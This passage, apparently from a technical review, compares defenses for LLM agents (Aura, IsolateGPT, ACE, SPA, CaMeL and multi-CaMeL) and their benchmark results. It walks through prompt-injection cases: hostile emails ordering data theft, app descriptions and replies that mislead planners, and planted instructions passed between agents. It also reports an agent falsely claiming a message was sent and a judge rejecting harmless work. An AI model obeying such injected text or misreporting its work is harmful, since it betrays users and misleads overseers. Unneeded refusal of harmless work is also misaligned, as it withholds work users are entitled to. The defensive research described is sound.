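Aura did better than Doubao on every measure, but the two systems differed in much more than the kernel. Aura ran on a simulated phone, where its application agents called mock interfaces. Its agents used Google's Gemini 3 Flash, while Doubao ran on its own models. Zou and colleagues did not test Aura with the kernel switched off or with individual checks removed, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the kernel.

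The structured interfaces probably explain much of the gain in speed and completed tasks. Doubao had trouble with a list of Bluetooth devices that kept refreshing while it analyzed a screenshot. When it tried to send a text message from a phone without a SIM card, it reported success although the screen showed a failure. A structured interface avoids both problems by returning a definite result, with or without a kernel. Real apps would respond less predictably than mock ones, and their developers would have to be willing to build these interfaces.

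Aura failed twice on the low-risk tasks. In one case, the kernel's judge wrongly classified a harmless operation as dangerous and rejected it. In the other, the system agent misread a success signal and repeated the same call until it reached the 800-second limit.

Both versions of Doubao resisted all 10 prompt injections, so Aura's whole reduction in harmful actions came from the other 35 tasks. Among these, Doubao-Standard failed 9 of the 15 tasks on ethical compliance, 7 of the 13 on private information, 3 of the 4 on bias and 1 of the 4 on offensive content. (One task belongs to two categories.) In many of these tasks, the user's own request leads to the harm. Identity cards and lists of domains help little when a genuine user asks a genuine app to do something objectionable.

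Zou and colleagues describe three of these cases in detail, and in each they credit a component that has to judge meaning:

- The user asked the agent to fill in the gaps in a memo about making an illegal chemical. The kernel's content filter and its judge detected the purpose and stopped the task.
- The user asked the agent to forward a memo that contained a passcode, along with a note that the passcode must not be included in the message. The judge noticed the contradiction and blocked the message.
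- The user asked the agent to comment on a post that contained hate speech. The social media agent refused, and the kernel treated its refusal as final.

The passcode case is hard to reconcile with the rule about markers. Text that an agent reads is supposed to have no authority, yet the judge was right to follow a restriction it found in the memo. A possible compromise is to let such text forbid actions but never authorize them. A hostile page could then obstruct a task but not redirect it. The hate speech case depended on the application agent behaving well, which a malicious or badly designed app would not have done.

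The provenance labels may also have helped. A kernel that often asks for confirmation will carry out few harmful tasks, and the paper does not report how often Aura asked. It also does not break down Aura's results by category or identify the two harmful tasks it carried out. The paper states that the filters have difficulty with coded language, such as a message about buying "snow" that refers to cocaine.

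A different model or prompt can also change results like these a great deal. In tests without a kernel, Lee and colleagues found that an agent using GPT-4o refused 31% of everyday high-risk tasks and one using Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 64%. In a separate comparison, also without a kernel, telling GPT-4o to consider safety before planning raised its refusals from 6% to 36%, while its success on low-risk tasks fell only from 84% to 82%. Aura's rate is lower than any of these agents achieved, but it used a newer model and a different sample of tasks.

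Another result from Lee and colleagues supports using a separate judge. They showed models the risky content on its own and asked whether it was dangerous. GPT-4o recognized 92% of the risks this way, but handled only 36% of them safely when acting as an agent. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet the figures were 92% and 66%. Gemini 1.5 Pro showed no such gap, at 80% and 82%. While pursuing a task, some models evidently overlook dangers that they would recognize if asked directly, as a separate judge would be.

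Doubao's perfect score on prompt injection is surprising, since GPT-4o resisted only 3 of the benchmark's 50 injection tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted 15. Zou and colleagues suspect that Doubao's developers had patched it against known patterns, citing its failure with the chemical memo. But the user in that case asked Doubao to complete the memo, so the failure was one of judgment about content and is weak evidence of how Doubao handles planted instructions. The benchmark leaves Aura's protection against hostile text largely untested. A better test would give Doubao and Aura the same new injections, ideally written by people who know how each system works.

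### AgentKernel and permissions that only shrink

In September 2026 the same group published *AgentKernel*, which extends the kernel from phones to agents in general. It reports no experiments, but it defines more carefully which parts the design has to trust. In Aura, the system agent's internal state counts as verified and its model works out the permissions. *AgentKernel* moves every agent out of the trusted computing base, along with its language model and application code, and assumes that any of them may act against the user.

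Agents can reach the outside world only through three adapters, which lead to the language model, tools and stored memory. The paper clearly claims complete mediation, but the claim holds only if agents have no other route. A password left in a configuration file or direct access to the disk would provide one. The paper makes whoever installs the system responsible for closing such routes.

It also lets them run the kernel either as a separate service or as a library inside the agent's own program. *AgentKernel* criticizes other products, including Microsoft's governance toolkit, because a compromised agent in the same process could alter the policy or call tools directly. The same objection applies to AgentKernel when it runs as a library, unless something outside the process also guards the resources.

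The design does include an outside guard for tools. It is necessary because, in the coding agents Li and colleagues tested, access checks sat in individual tools, so an agent could write a file through the command shell after the file tool had blocked the write. *AgentKernel* would list the permitted files and network addresses before each tool starts, and have the Linux kernel enforce the list with eBPF, a mechanism for running small checked programs inside that kernel. The list would also apply to any program the tool starts. Other operating systems offer limited support for eBPF and would need an equivalent.

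Permissions combine by intersection:

`S_eff = S_dev ∩ S_ops ∩ S_ctx`

An agent may do only what its developer declared (`S_dev`), its operator granted (`S_ops`) and the current context allows (`S_ctx`). One overly generous policy therefore cannot override a stricter one. The same principle governs delegation. When agent `A_0` creates `A_1`, which creates `A_2`, and so on, their ceilings satisfy

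`S_max(A_n) ⊆ … ⊆ S_max(A_1) ⊆ S_max(A_0)`

The kernel checks each delegation before it issues the new agent's identity card. Suppose the rail agent may search fares and hold seats, and it creates a helper that may only hold seats. No later policy can let the helper search fares, and no agent further down the chain can regain that permission. The kernel also limits the length of the chain, and a helper's card expires no later than its parent's. Revoking the parent's card cancels every card below it.

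This improves on current practice, since Li and colleagues found that sub-agents in the coding tools inherit their parents' permissions. But the formula only prevents authority from growing along the chain. A helper can still have the same permissions as its parent, and least privilege requires someone to reduce them. A helper can also misuse the permissions it properly holds, as Hardy's compiler did.

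Delegation by this rule can also concentrate authority in the system agent. If the system agent creates the payment agent, it must have permission to pay, because an agent can't pass on a permission it lacks. Aura was designed to avoid concentrating authority in the agent that sees the most and is most exposed to other agents' text. Registering the payment agent separately doesn't clearly solve this. When two registered agents cooperate, *AgentKernel* limits the session to permissions they both have, so on a literal reading, a system agent without permission to pay could not ask the payment agent to pay. Tokens limited to a single payment would make the problem less serious.

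*AgentKernel* also tries to solve Aura's problem with derived data. A session might contain a user's seat preference, a private email and text from a web page. Labeling the whole session would make everything in it both untrusted and secret, and most of it would become useless. The kernel would instead divide the session into pieces with known origins, work out which pieces support each new item in memory, and give the item the least restrictive label consistent with those pieces. The seat preference would then stay trusted. The paper concedes that an attacker could write text that blurs the boundaries between pieces, which might leave a dangerous item with a harmless label. Labeling whole sessions avoids this error, so dividing them is less secure, though it keeps more of the data usable.

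The authors acknowledge other gaps that matter for any safety argument:

- Two language models remain inside the trusted computing base. One filters incoming text and the other judges doubtful actions. Nobody has yet established how well they resist attack in this role.
- The trusted base is large, and nobody has tried to minimize it. It includes a remote registry, the local kernel, the adapters, part of the operating system, the two models and the cryptography. Anyone who stole the registry's signing key could forge identities for any agent.
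- The guarantees assume correct policies, but the design doesn't settle who writes an agent's permission ceiling or how anyone checks a tool's declared needs against what it does.
- Measurements of speed and of resistance to attack are still missing. So are machine-checked proofs, even of the rule that permissions only shrink.

The last proof looks feasible because the rule concerns sets and signatures, not meaning. But it would cover much less than the protection claimed for the system. No method comparable to seL4's exists for proving that a language model recognizes a malicious request.

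### Similar ideas on real Android

Some of these mechanisms have already run on more than a simulated phone. *AOHP* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) modifies Android itself to support agents. Its team, from Tsinghua, Peking University and the University of Hong Kong, is not the one behind Aura, and published the code in June 2026. The system gives agents structured descriptions of the screen, direct commands, background displays and a record of notifications that would otherwise disappear. A single agent does all the work, so the project doesn't test Aura's division between a system agent and application agents.

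It does allow a fairer comparison of interfaces. Zhao and colleagues ran the same agent, the open-source OpenClaw, on ordinary Android and on their modified version. They tested it on 30 tasks in real apps, with partial credit for unfinished work. The average completion rate rose from 54.44% to 75.56%, and the number of fully solved tasks from 13 to 20. On the 11 tasks that the agent solved on both systems, the total time fell from 33.94 minutes to 18.93. The agent was therefore about 1.8 times as fast on the modified system, whereas Aura was more than six times as fast as Doubao. The tasks differ, but the contrast suggests that better interfaces help and that much of Aura's advantage comes from its mock apps or its faster model.

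AOHP's security measures focus on keeping private data from leaving the phone, whereas Aura's labels mainly guard against untrusted data coming in. AOHP keeps card numbers, addresses and similar data in a vault and shows the agent only a placeholder, such as "payment card" with an identifier. To pay for the train, the agent would ask a trusted component to put the card number into the payment form. That component checks the policy, asks the user if necessary and fills in the field without revealing the number to the agent. A hostile page could not make the agent disclose a number it has never seen, but it could still get the agent to request a payment to the wrong party, so the user's consent remains essential.

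Zhao and colleagues tested this part on one payment app, which they built for the purpose and annotated to mark its sensitive fields. The system passed all five checks. The agent saw placeholders instead of account details, harmless actions went through without extra approval, and payments required the user's consent. The system also refused requests outside the declared policy and removed private details from transaction notifications. These results show that the mechanisms can work in a modified Android system, but the checks covered only expected behavior, not attempts by an attacker to defeat the mechanisms. In apps without annotations, AOHP relies on detection rules to find the sensitive fields, and any field they miss reaches the agent as plain text.

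## Isolating applications around a hub: IsolateGPT and ACE

Aura's application agents run in separate sandboxes and communicate through a kernel. IsolateGPT used a similar layout earlier, and because its code is public, other researchers could attack it. *ISOLATEGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, describes a design for chatbots that support third-party apps. Each app consists of a description in ordinary language and functions that the model can call. A typical chatbot gives all the apps' text to one model, so any app can affect how the model uses the others.

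### The hub and its spokes

IsolateGPT runs each app in a separate process, called a spoke, with its own language model and memory. The operating system limits what each process can do, and an app's network requests can go only to its own internet domain. A trusted hub connects the spokes to the user and to one another. The hub keeps a memory of all conversations and uses a language model, called the planner, to choose the apps for each request.

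Messages between the hub and the spokes pass through operators, which are ordinary programs without a language model. An operator follows fixed steps and checks that each message has the right format, so hostile text cannot make it depart from those steps. The hub's operator is the part of IsolateGPT closest to a governing kernel.

Wu and colleagues illustrate the design with a request to email John Doe a file, "annual_report.pdf", from the user's cloud drive:

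1. The hub's operator receives the request and consults the planner, which reads it along with earlier conversation and the apps' descriptions. The planner selects the email app and expects it to need the drive app. If the user has two suitable email apps, the user chooses between them.
2. The hub looks in its memory for useful data, such as John's address. With the user's permission, the operator passes the request and the data to the email spoke.
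3. The email spoke's model makes its own detailed plan. It sees a list of functions that apps can offer but not which apps the user has. Since it needs a file, its operator asks the hub for that function, and the user has to consent.
4. The hub's operator replies with the required message formats and a temporary identifier that stands in for the drive app's name.
5. The email spoke sends its request for the file. The hub forwards it to the drive spoke once the user consents.
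6. The drive spoke's operator checks the format, and its model uses the app to fetch the file. The reply returns through the hub, again with the user's consent.
7. The email spoke prepares the message. Sending it is irreversible, so the user has to approve that too.

The user may therefore face five permission requests for one email. Users can reduce the number by granting a permission for a session or permanently instead of for one action, but they cannot permanently approve irreversible actions. The hub also compares each spoke's request with the hub's plan and adds a warning if the request does not match. A request for the drive would carry no warning here, because the plan includes it.

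Wu and colleagues assume that the language model and the computer it runs on have not been compromised, but that hostile text can manipulate the model. They treat the apps, and any emails or web pages the apps read, as potentially malicious. If a hostile email takes over the email app, IsolateGPT is designed only to keep the attack from spreading to other apps. Wu and colleagues also assume that someone has vetted the apps' descriptions before the planner reads them.

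### Which attacks isolation stopped

For comparison, Wu and colleagues built VanillaGPT, which has the same features but runs all apps together. They tried four cases on both systems:

- A ride-hailing app, Quick Ride, tried to add $10 to the fare of its competitor, Metro Hail. This worked in VanillaGPT, but IsolateGPT reported the true fares.
- A hostile email told the model to send out a private document from the user's drive and delete the evidence. VanillaGPT did so. In IsolateGPT, the email app needed the user's consent to reach the drive.
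- A user told a medical app about recent heart surgery and later booked a flight. VanillaGPT passed the medical details to the travel app. IsolateGPT's hub also tried to share them, but the user refused permission.
- A fiction-writing app told the model to be imaginative, while a medical app told it to be factual. Asked about fatigue and pain, VanillaGPT mixed a story with a diagnosis. IsolateGPT used only the medical app.

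Isolation alone was enough in the cases about fares and fiction. In the other two cases, it gave the user a chance to refuse, and the tester's instructions for reproducing the experiments include refusing.

The larger test used 1,598 attacks. Most came from InjecAgent, a benchmark in which an app's reply contains a planted instruction. Wu and colleagues added 544 that target data stored in the system itself.

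| Aim of the attack | Attacks | Succeeded in VanillaGPT | Led to a permission request in IsolateGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make another app do harm | 510 | About 23% | About 6% |
| Steal another app's data | 544 | About 34% | About 15% |
| Steal data stored in the system | 544 | About 3% | About 2% |
| All | 1,598 | 20.2% | 7.6% |

In this test, an attack could succeed in IsolateGPT only if the user granted a permission. So even a user who approved everything would have let through at most 7.6% of the attacks, compared with 20.2% for VanillaGPT. Each of these permission requests carried a warning, so a user who always obeyed the warnings would have stopped every attack. But Wu and colleagues don't report how often harmless requests trigger the same warning. If it appears often, users will probably learn to ignore it.

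### The cost of separate processes

Isolation did not make IsolateGPT less useful on benchmarks from LangChain, a toolkit for building agents. IsolateGPT and the non-isolated system it was compared with both correctly answered every query that needed one app or several independent apps, and 95% of those that required apps to exchange data. On queries without apps, their answers were about equally close to the expected text.

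IsolateGPT was slower, though its overhead stayed under 30% for 75.73% of the queries. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, also summarizes the overhead as under 30% for most queries. This is accurate, but 42 of the 103 queries used no apps at all, so isolation had little to do. Those with several apps took about twice as long as in VanillaGPT:

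| Type of query | Queries | VanillaGPT | IsolateGPT | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No apps | 42 | 19.5 s | 21.4 s | 10% |
| One app | 20 | 32.0 s | 39.2 s | 22% |
| Several independent apps | 20 | 30.3 s | 65.3 s | 116% |
| Several apps exchanging data | 21 | 24.7 s | 49.3 s | 99% |

These times exclude how long a user would take to decide on permissions, because the test granted every permission automatically. On a sample of the queries, IsolateGPT also cost 1.85 times as much to run.

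Running apps in separate processes causes very little of the delay. For queries with several apps, over 96% of the extra time went into planning and retrieving memories, because the hub and every spoke do both with their own models. IsolateGPT would therefore gain little from a faster sandbox such as DeltaBox, which, according to the review, saves and restores an agent's state in under ten milliseconds. Planning less often would help more. The test also started every spoke from scratch, which a system in regular use could avoid.

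### How an isolated app can still influence the hub

Li, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *ACE*, returned to the example of the two ride-hailing apps and found three ways for Quick Ride to interfere with its competitor, despite the isolation. They demonstrated all three on IsolateGPT's public code:

- Quick Ride's description told the planner to leave Metro Hail out. The user saw only Quick Ride's fare and didn't learn that the planner had excluded the other app.
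- Quick Ride's reply contained an instruction about both fares. IsolateGPT then reported Metro Hail's fare as $85, although Metro Hail had returned $54.
- Quick Ride's reply falsely claimed that criminals were using all the fare apps. IsolateGPT stopped before it called Metro Hail and told the user only that there was a technical error.

In each case, Quick Ride stayed inside its own process. But the hub has to read the apps' descriptions to know what they can do, and their replies to decide what to do next. In the code that Li, Mallick and colleagues tested, a language model in the hub reads each reply before it chooses the next app. Wu and colleagues instead describe a separate spoke, without an app, that combines the fares. That doesn't solve the problem, because the model in that spoke still reads Quick Ride's text alongside Metro Hail's.

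Wu and colleagues assumed that someone would vet descriptions, and the attack through the description violates that assumption. The attacks through replies are more damaging to the design, because IsolateGPT treats replies as untrusted and is supposed to keep one app from affecting another. Li, Mallick and colleagues tried each attack on a single example and give no success rates, but one example is enough to refute a claim that isolation makes such attacks impossible.

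The permission requests offer limited protection here. Users can screen messages between spokes, but the hub's warnings mainly detect an app making an unexpected request of another app, which Quick Ride did not do. The warnings also depend on the hub's plan, so an app whose description can change the plan may be able to make a suspicious request look expected.

Isolating the workers does not protect the coordinator from the messages they send it. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes five boundaries in an agent system, including those between agents, between an agent and its tools, and between an agent and the place where its actions run. An attack can start at one boundary and spread across others. IsolateGPT kept the apps apart, but every app still had a channel to the hub, and the hub could act on all of them. In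 experiments on other multi-agent systems, researchers have hijacked coordinators in the same way.

The damage could be much worse than a wrong fare. In their conference slides, Mallick, Rose and colleagues (2026) give the example of a calculator whose description leads an ordinary planner to delete the user's files.

### ACE: planning without looking at the apps

ACE, short for Abstract-Concrete-Execute, keeps the apps' text away from the planner. A language model first reads the user's request and invents the "abstract apps" it would need, each with a name, a description and specified types of input and output. The model then writes a complete plan as a short program. For the email to John Doe, the plan might be:

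```
report = FileFetcher("annual_report.pdf")
result = EmailSender("John Doe", report)
```

Neither `FileFetcher` nor `EmailSender` exists yet. The planner doesn't know which apps the user has, so no app's description can influence the plan. The plan can contain conditions and loops, but nothing can rewrite it once execution begins. CaMeL, a related design, also fixes the plan before it reads any outside data.

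ACE next matches each abstract app to a real one. It discards real apps whose descriptions are too different, and a language model then compares each remaining app with the abstract one separately, so Quick Ride's description can no longer exclude Metro Hail. If a pair fits, the model writes a little code to convert the inputs and outputs. But the model still reads the apps' descriptions, so an app can still describe itself falsely to get selected.

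If several apps fit, the 2025 version of ACE prefers the plan that needs fewer privileges, such as access to files or the network. It ranks one plan above another only if the first plan's privileges are a strict subset of the second's. For example, a plan that needs network and file access ranks above one that needs network, file and system access. If each plan needs a privilege the other doesn't, the two are not comparable. ACE breaks ties at random.

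Before anything runs, ACE checks where private data could go. Each piece of data has a label, such as {financial} or {personal, medical}, and each app has a clearance of the same form. If the plan passes data `x₁, …, xₙ` to an app `f`, the check requires

`label(x₁) ∪ … ∪ label(xₙ) ⊆ clearance(f)`

A plan that loads bank details and sends them through an email app cleared only for personal data fails this check. ACE labels an app's output with the app's full clearance, because the app may have used any data it was allowed to see. If a secret determines which branch of the program runs, whatever that branch produces also inherits the secret's label. ACE repeats the analysis of a loop until the labels stop changing, which catches data that would leak only on a later iteration.

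This check examines every branch of the plan in advance, so it can catch leaks that Schneider's monitors miss. But it depends on users to label their data and requests correctly. In addition, the planning language is a restricted form of Python, whose behavior is complex, and Li, Mallick and colleagues (2026) state in the final version of *ACE* that they cannot formally guarantee that the check is sound.

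During execution, each app runs in its own container with limited privileges and receives only the data it needs. A central program, the orchestrator, passes all messages and checks their types. When Quick Ride returned an instruction where the plan required a number, ACE reported an error for Quick Ride and still displayed Metro Hail's fare. A type check would not catch hostile text where the plan requires text, as when an app returns a document to be summarized. The hostile text might corrupt the summary, but it could not add a step to the plan.

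### Results on benchmarks

ACE stopped all three attacks that had worked on IsolateGPT. In InjecAgent's 1,054 original cases, no planted instruction caused ACE to call an attacker's app, whichever language model it used. In 2,000 trials on Agent Security Bench, another set of planted instructions, ACE called an attacker's app three times. Each time, the app's description suited the user's request, so Li, Mallick and colleagues don't count these calls as security failures. The planted text indeed had no effect, but a malicious app still ran.

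ACE's perfect score on InjecAgent mostly confirms that the code follows the design, because the planner never reads the replies that contain the planted instructions. The test also measures only which apps ran, not whether a false value reached the user or another app.

How often ACE called the right app on InjecAgent depended heavily on the model. It did so in 85.3% of cases with its best combination of models, but in only about 60% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Qwen 2.5. On the LangChain tasks, where the answers also have to be correct, ACE did worse than IsolateGPT:

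| Task | IsolateGPT correct (GPT-4) | ACE correct (GPT-4.1) | ACE's time | ACE's cost per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing a word with one tool | 100% | 95% | 11.7 s | $0.01 |
| Typing a word with 26 tools | 100% | 80% | 21.0 s | $0.27 |
| Answering questions from a database | 95% | 85.7% | 14.7 s | $0.10 |

ACE took less time than IsolateGPT on all three tasks, but it used a newer model, so the comparison is weak evidence about the designs. ACE needs more computation as the number of apps grows, because the matching model may have to compare every abstract app with every real one. On the simplest task, running the plan took 5.6 of ACE's 11.7 seconds, mostly to set up containers and pass messages between them. Process isolation therefore accounts for a larger share of the delay in ACE than in IsolateGPT.

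Many failures come from planning without knowing which apps are available. Given the request "Find my future flight", the planner invented a tool that searches for flights by origin, destination and date. The user's real app searched existing reservations, which was presumably what the user wanted, but the matching model rejected it because the descriptions differed. An ordinary planner would have had the reservation app's description and interpreted the request correctly. The final version of ACE lets a trusted source describe the agent's surroundings in general terms, which should prevent some of these mistakes. The description must not include anything the apps' developers wrote.

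### A successor with less optimistic results

Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, built a system that can plan with either the real tools in view or abstract ones, as in ACE. They tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks involving office work, chat, travel and banking, with 949 attack runs. Without attacks, the system completed 53.0% of the tasks when the planner could see the real tools. With abstract tools, it completed 14.1% of the tasks and none of those involving travel. About three-quarters of the runs with abstract tools ended because the system could not match an abstract tool to a real one.

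Girrens and Wang tested their own version of the matching step, not ACE itself. They used a small model, GPT-5.4-nano, and a stronger one might do much better. Still, the result suggests that ACE's scores of 80% and above depend on simpler tasks or careful tuning.

The security benefit was also hard to see. Only four of the 949 attacks succeeded when the planner could see the real tools, and none did with abstract tools. But AgentDojo puts its hostile text in the tools' replies, which SPA's planner doesn't read in either mode. Abstract planning is meant to resist hostile tool descriptions, and the benchmark contains none, so it measures the drawbacks of ACE's main idea but not its security benefit.

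SPA also addresses a weakness of fixed plans, which is that an attacker can still tamper with the data they use. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an invoice on which an attacker has put a false account number. The plan (read the invoice, then pay it) is correct, but the money goes to the attacker. SPA therefore adds trust labels like Aura's to secrecy labels like ACE's. It rejects any plan in which untrusted data would reach a sensitive action, whereas Aura would ask the user to confirm.

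With these checks in place and the real tools visible, no attacks succeeded, but the share of completed tasks fell from 53.0% to 29.0%. Many legitimate tasks require what the rule forbids. Paying a genuine invoice, for example, means using an account number that someone else wrote. Girrens and Wang suggest letting a specific, limited check raise the trust level of a particular value.

ACE handles each request separately, whereas SPA can reuse earlier results. If the user asks on Tuesday to pay Monday's invoice, SPA's planner sees a description of the stored result but not its contents, and the result keeps its labels. On a version of AgentDojo that splits tasks over several requests, SPA without its label checks completed 62.5% of tasks. Showing the planner the stored contents raised this to 65.9%, while successful attacks rose from 0.3% to 0.6%. The difference in security may be larger in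 practice, because Girrens and Wang did not design these attacks to stay in memory and take effect on a later request.

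## Fixing the plan before reading the data: CaMeL and monitors with proofs

ACE and SPA fix the plan before any app returns data. CaMeL (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, 2025) does the same and also records where every value in the plan came from. An interpreter, an ordinary program rather than a language model, checks that record before each tool call. It acts as a governing kernel because it can refuse a call regardless of what the models have written.

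### Two models and an interpreter

CaMeL builds on a proposal by the software developer Simon Willison for assistants with two language models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but never reads emails, web pages or other outside text. The quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. It stores its answers under names such as `$email-summary-1`, and the privileged model can use these names to pass the answers on without seeing what they contain.

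Debenedetti and colleagues found a flaw in this arrangement, as Willison (2025) acknowledges in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. The quarantined model has to extract the address from the notes. If an attacker has edited them, the model may return the attacker's address, and the assistant will send the document to the wrong person even though it followed the correct plan.

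In CaMeL, the privileged model writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. The interpreter runs the program and gives each value provenance labels, which here also record who may read it. (The paper calls these labels "capabilities", but they describe data and are not tokens that grant authority.) In simplified form, the plan for Bob's document might look like this:

```
notes    = read_notes("last meeting")
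           # source: notes
address  = ask_quarantined("Find Bob's address", notes)
           # source: notes
name     = ask_quarantined("Find the document's name", notes)
           # source: notes
document = fetch_file(name)
           # source: drive, notes    readers: user, Bob
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
           # CHECK: is the recipient trusted, and may they read this?
```

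The check on the last line is a policy. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes CaMeL's policies as Python functions that receive the proposed call, its arguments and their labels, and return "allow" or "deny". If the notes give an address that the user already trusts, the email goes out. Otherwise, the interpreter stops the call and can ask the user to approve it. An attacker might instead change the document's name, so that Bob receives a list of salaries. A policy that checked only the recipient would miss this, but one that also checked whether the recipient may read the document would catch it.

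The privileged model does read the descriptions of the available tools. CaMeL therefore lacks ACE's protection against an app whose description misleads the planner.

Because the program is written before it runs, a checker can also examine it in advance. *CaMeLoT* proposes using temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events, for this check. The aim is to cover liveness properties as well, which Schneider's monitors cannot enforce.

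### CaMeL on AgentDojo

*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) ran CaMeL with its policies switched on. The test used AgentDojo with 629 attacks, fewer than Girrens and Wang used, and nobody was available to approve blocked calls.

| Agent's model | Attacks that succeeded, no defense | Attacks that succeeded, CaMeL | Tasks completed without attacks, no defense | Tasks completed without attacks, CaMeL |
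|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 47.0% | 0.2% | 82.7% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 28.3% | 0.4% | 87.0% | 40.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.3% | 0.0% | 29.8% | 26.5% |

CaMeL stopped almost every attack, but the two more capable agents completed fewer than half as many tasks with it as they did without it. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a similar result from a separate run of CaMeL's published code, in which no attacks succeeded and the agent completed 29 of the 97 tasks. Completion rates would probably be higher if a user could approve calls, though neither test shows by how much. CaMeL also needs more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that it used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median AgentDojo task.

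The policies matter as much as the fixed plan. In tests reported in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one of the models when CaMeL's policy checks were off. CaMeL blocked every attack when the checks were on, but it completed far fewer tasks.

Two more injections worked without policies for a different reason. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, so the privileged model wrote a loop that called whichever tool the file named. The plan was fixed, but the file still controlled which tools were called. Debenedetti and colleagues had met a similar case in their own evaluation, where a document contained instructions to make a payment, and they placed it outside the attacks CaMeL is meant to stop. When a user tells an agent to obey a document, labelling the instructions with their source doesn't settle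 whether the user would have wanted them.

### Objections to fixed plans

Many tasks can't be planned in advance because each step depends on what the last one found. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent repairing software, where each patch changes the next failure. A planner can write some alternatives into the program, such as what to do if a fare page doesn't load, but it can't foresee every failure. Hempel and colleagues ran tests on AgentDyn, a benchmark of 60 open-ended tasks, but left out CaMeL because it writes its whole program before the task begins.

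One reply is to accept the restriction. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) proposes giving up agents' ability to do arbitrary tasks in return for security. This seems reasonable for a ticket-booking service, but is harder to accept for a general phone assistant.

Writing more alternatives into the plan also gives an attacker more to choose from. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends CaMeL to agents that operate a screen, using 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. In its tests, an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice could get the agent to respond as if it were a real notice. The attack influenced which planned step ran without adding a new one. Comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code caught a simple version of the disguise but not a more careful one.

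Private data can also leak through the choice of steps. If a plan emails the hotel only when the user's medical letter mentions a wheelchair, the email's arrival reveals something about the letter. ACE's rule for branches would catch this, but it also blocks more messages that are harmless. Chinaei (2026) points out in *Causality Laundering* that refusals can leak information too, since an agent denied access to a record may infer that the record exists and pass that on.

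Willison worries more about the user, because people who face constant requests for approval tend to say yes to everything. Even a security researcher, Troy Hunt, fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. Labels reduce the number of requests. CaMeL can email a known contact without asking, whereas IsolateGPT might ask five times about one email. But this reduction depends on policies that specify which contacts and sources to trust, and someone has to write and maintain them. Willison has worked on application security for two decades and still finds Amazon's permissions system difficult. He hopes for well-chosen defaults, which would move most of the work from users to developers.

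### When one CaMeL agent calls another

CaMeL was designed for a single agent. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested whether a system stays secure when every agent in it runs CaMeL. They built an orchestrator that could call a database agent and a notification agent. The user asked the orchestrator to send Julie a Slack message summarizing job applicants' details. The database contained a planted instruction to email the details to an outside address.

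The database agent and the orchestrator kept to their plans because the planted text was only a value in their programs. But the orchestrator then put the summary into its request to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its privileged model read the planted instruction and added the outside email to its plan, even though all three agents had followed CaMeL's rules.

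Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this problem is general when agents call other agents as tools. They assume that a user can ask an agent to use one tool and pass the result to another. If the system has at least two agents and any tool returns untrusted data, then that data can influence an agent's plan for some request.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into an instruction and a set of named values. The receiving agent's privileged model reads only the instruction, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The values keep their labels as they pass between agents. For example, to have a train booked, the orchestrator would write "Book the train in `choice`" and put the train's details in `choice`.

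They compared the designs on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, using five models and 949 attacks for each. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without a defense, 0.2% when each agent ran ordinary CaMeL, and none with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that got past ordinary CaMeL did so by crossing from one agent's data into another's instructions. Without a defense, the success rate ranged from 0% against GPT-5.5 to 36.1% against GPT-4.1.

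On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, running CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points, so the restrictions may lower completion rates less as models improve.

These tests ran without policies, so they only measured whether an attack could change a plan. A false account number could still pass between agents as a value. Even so, the rule about instructions would suit a kernel that handles all messages between agents, as Aura's does. The kernel could enforce it by checking labels, without interpreting the text.

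### Which designs have proofs

Proving that a design prevents hijacking requires a definition of hijacking. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) defines it by comparing the agent with an imaginary reference agent, which follows the same plan under the same monitor and reads untrusted text as data, but never obeys instructions in it. A rule that untrusted data must never influence actions would be too strict, as SPA's tests showed.

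For a run `τ` of either agent, let `T(τ)` be the list of trusted inputs, such as the user's request, and let `TE(τ)` be the list of trusted inputs and effects in the order they occur. The agent has relative integrity if, for any two of its runs `τ₁` and `τ₂`,

`T(τ₁) = T(τ₂)` and `TE(τ₁) ≠ TE(τ₂)`

implies that the reference has runs `ρ₁` and `ρ₂`, with corresponding starting points, for which

`TE(ρ₁) = TE(τ₁)` and `TE(ρ₂) = TE(τ₂)`.

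Relative integrity requires that if something other than the trusted inputs changed what the agent did, the reference could do the same thing after reading some untrusted text of its own. An instruction planted on an invoice might make the agent pay Mallory in addition to the real payee. This violates relative integrity, because the reference makes only one payment. Paying Mallory instead of the real payee doesn't violate it, because the reference would also pay her if the invoice named her. The property therefore doesn't protect against a false account number on an invoice. Relative security similarly requires that the reference could produce any leak the agent produces.

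Dongol modeled small agents with common defenses and used Isabelle/HOL to prove which properties each one has:

| Defense in the modeled agent | Relative security (leaks) | Relative integrity (actions) |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke risky tools at the first untrusted read | Holds | Holds |
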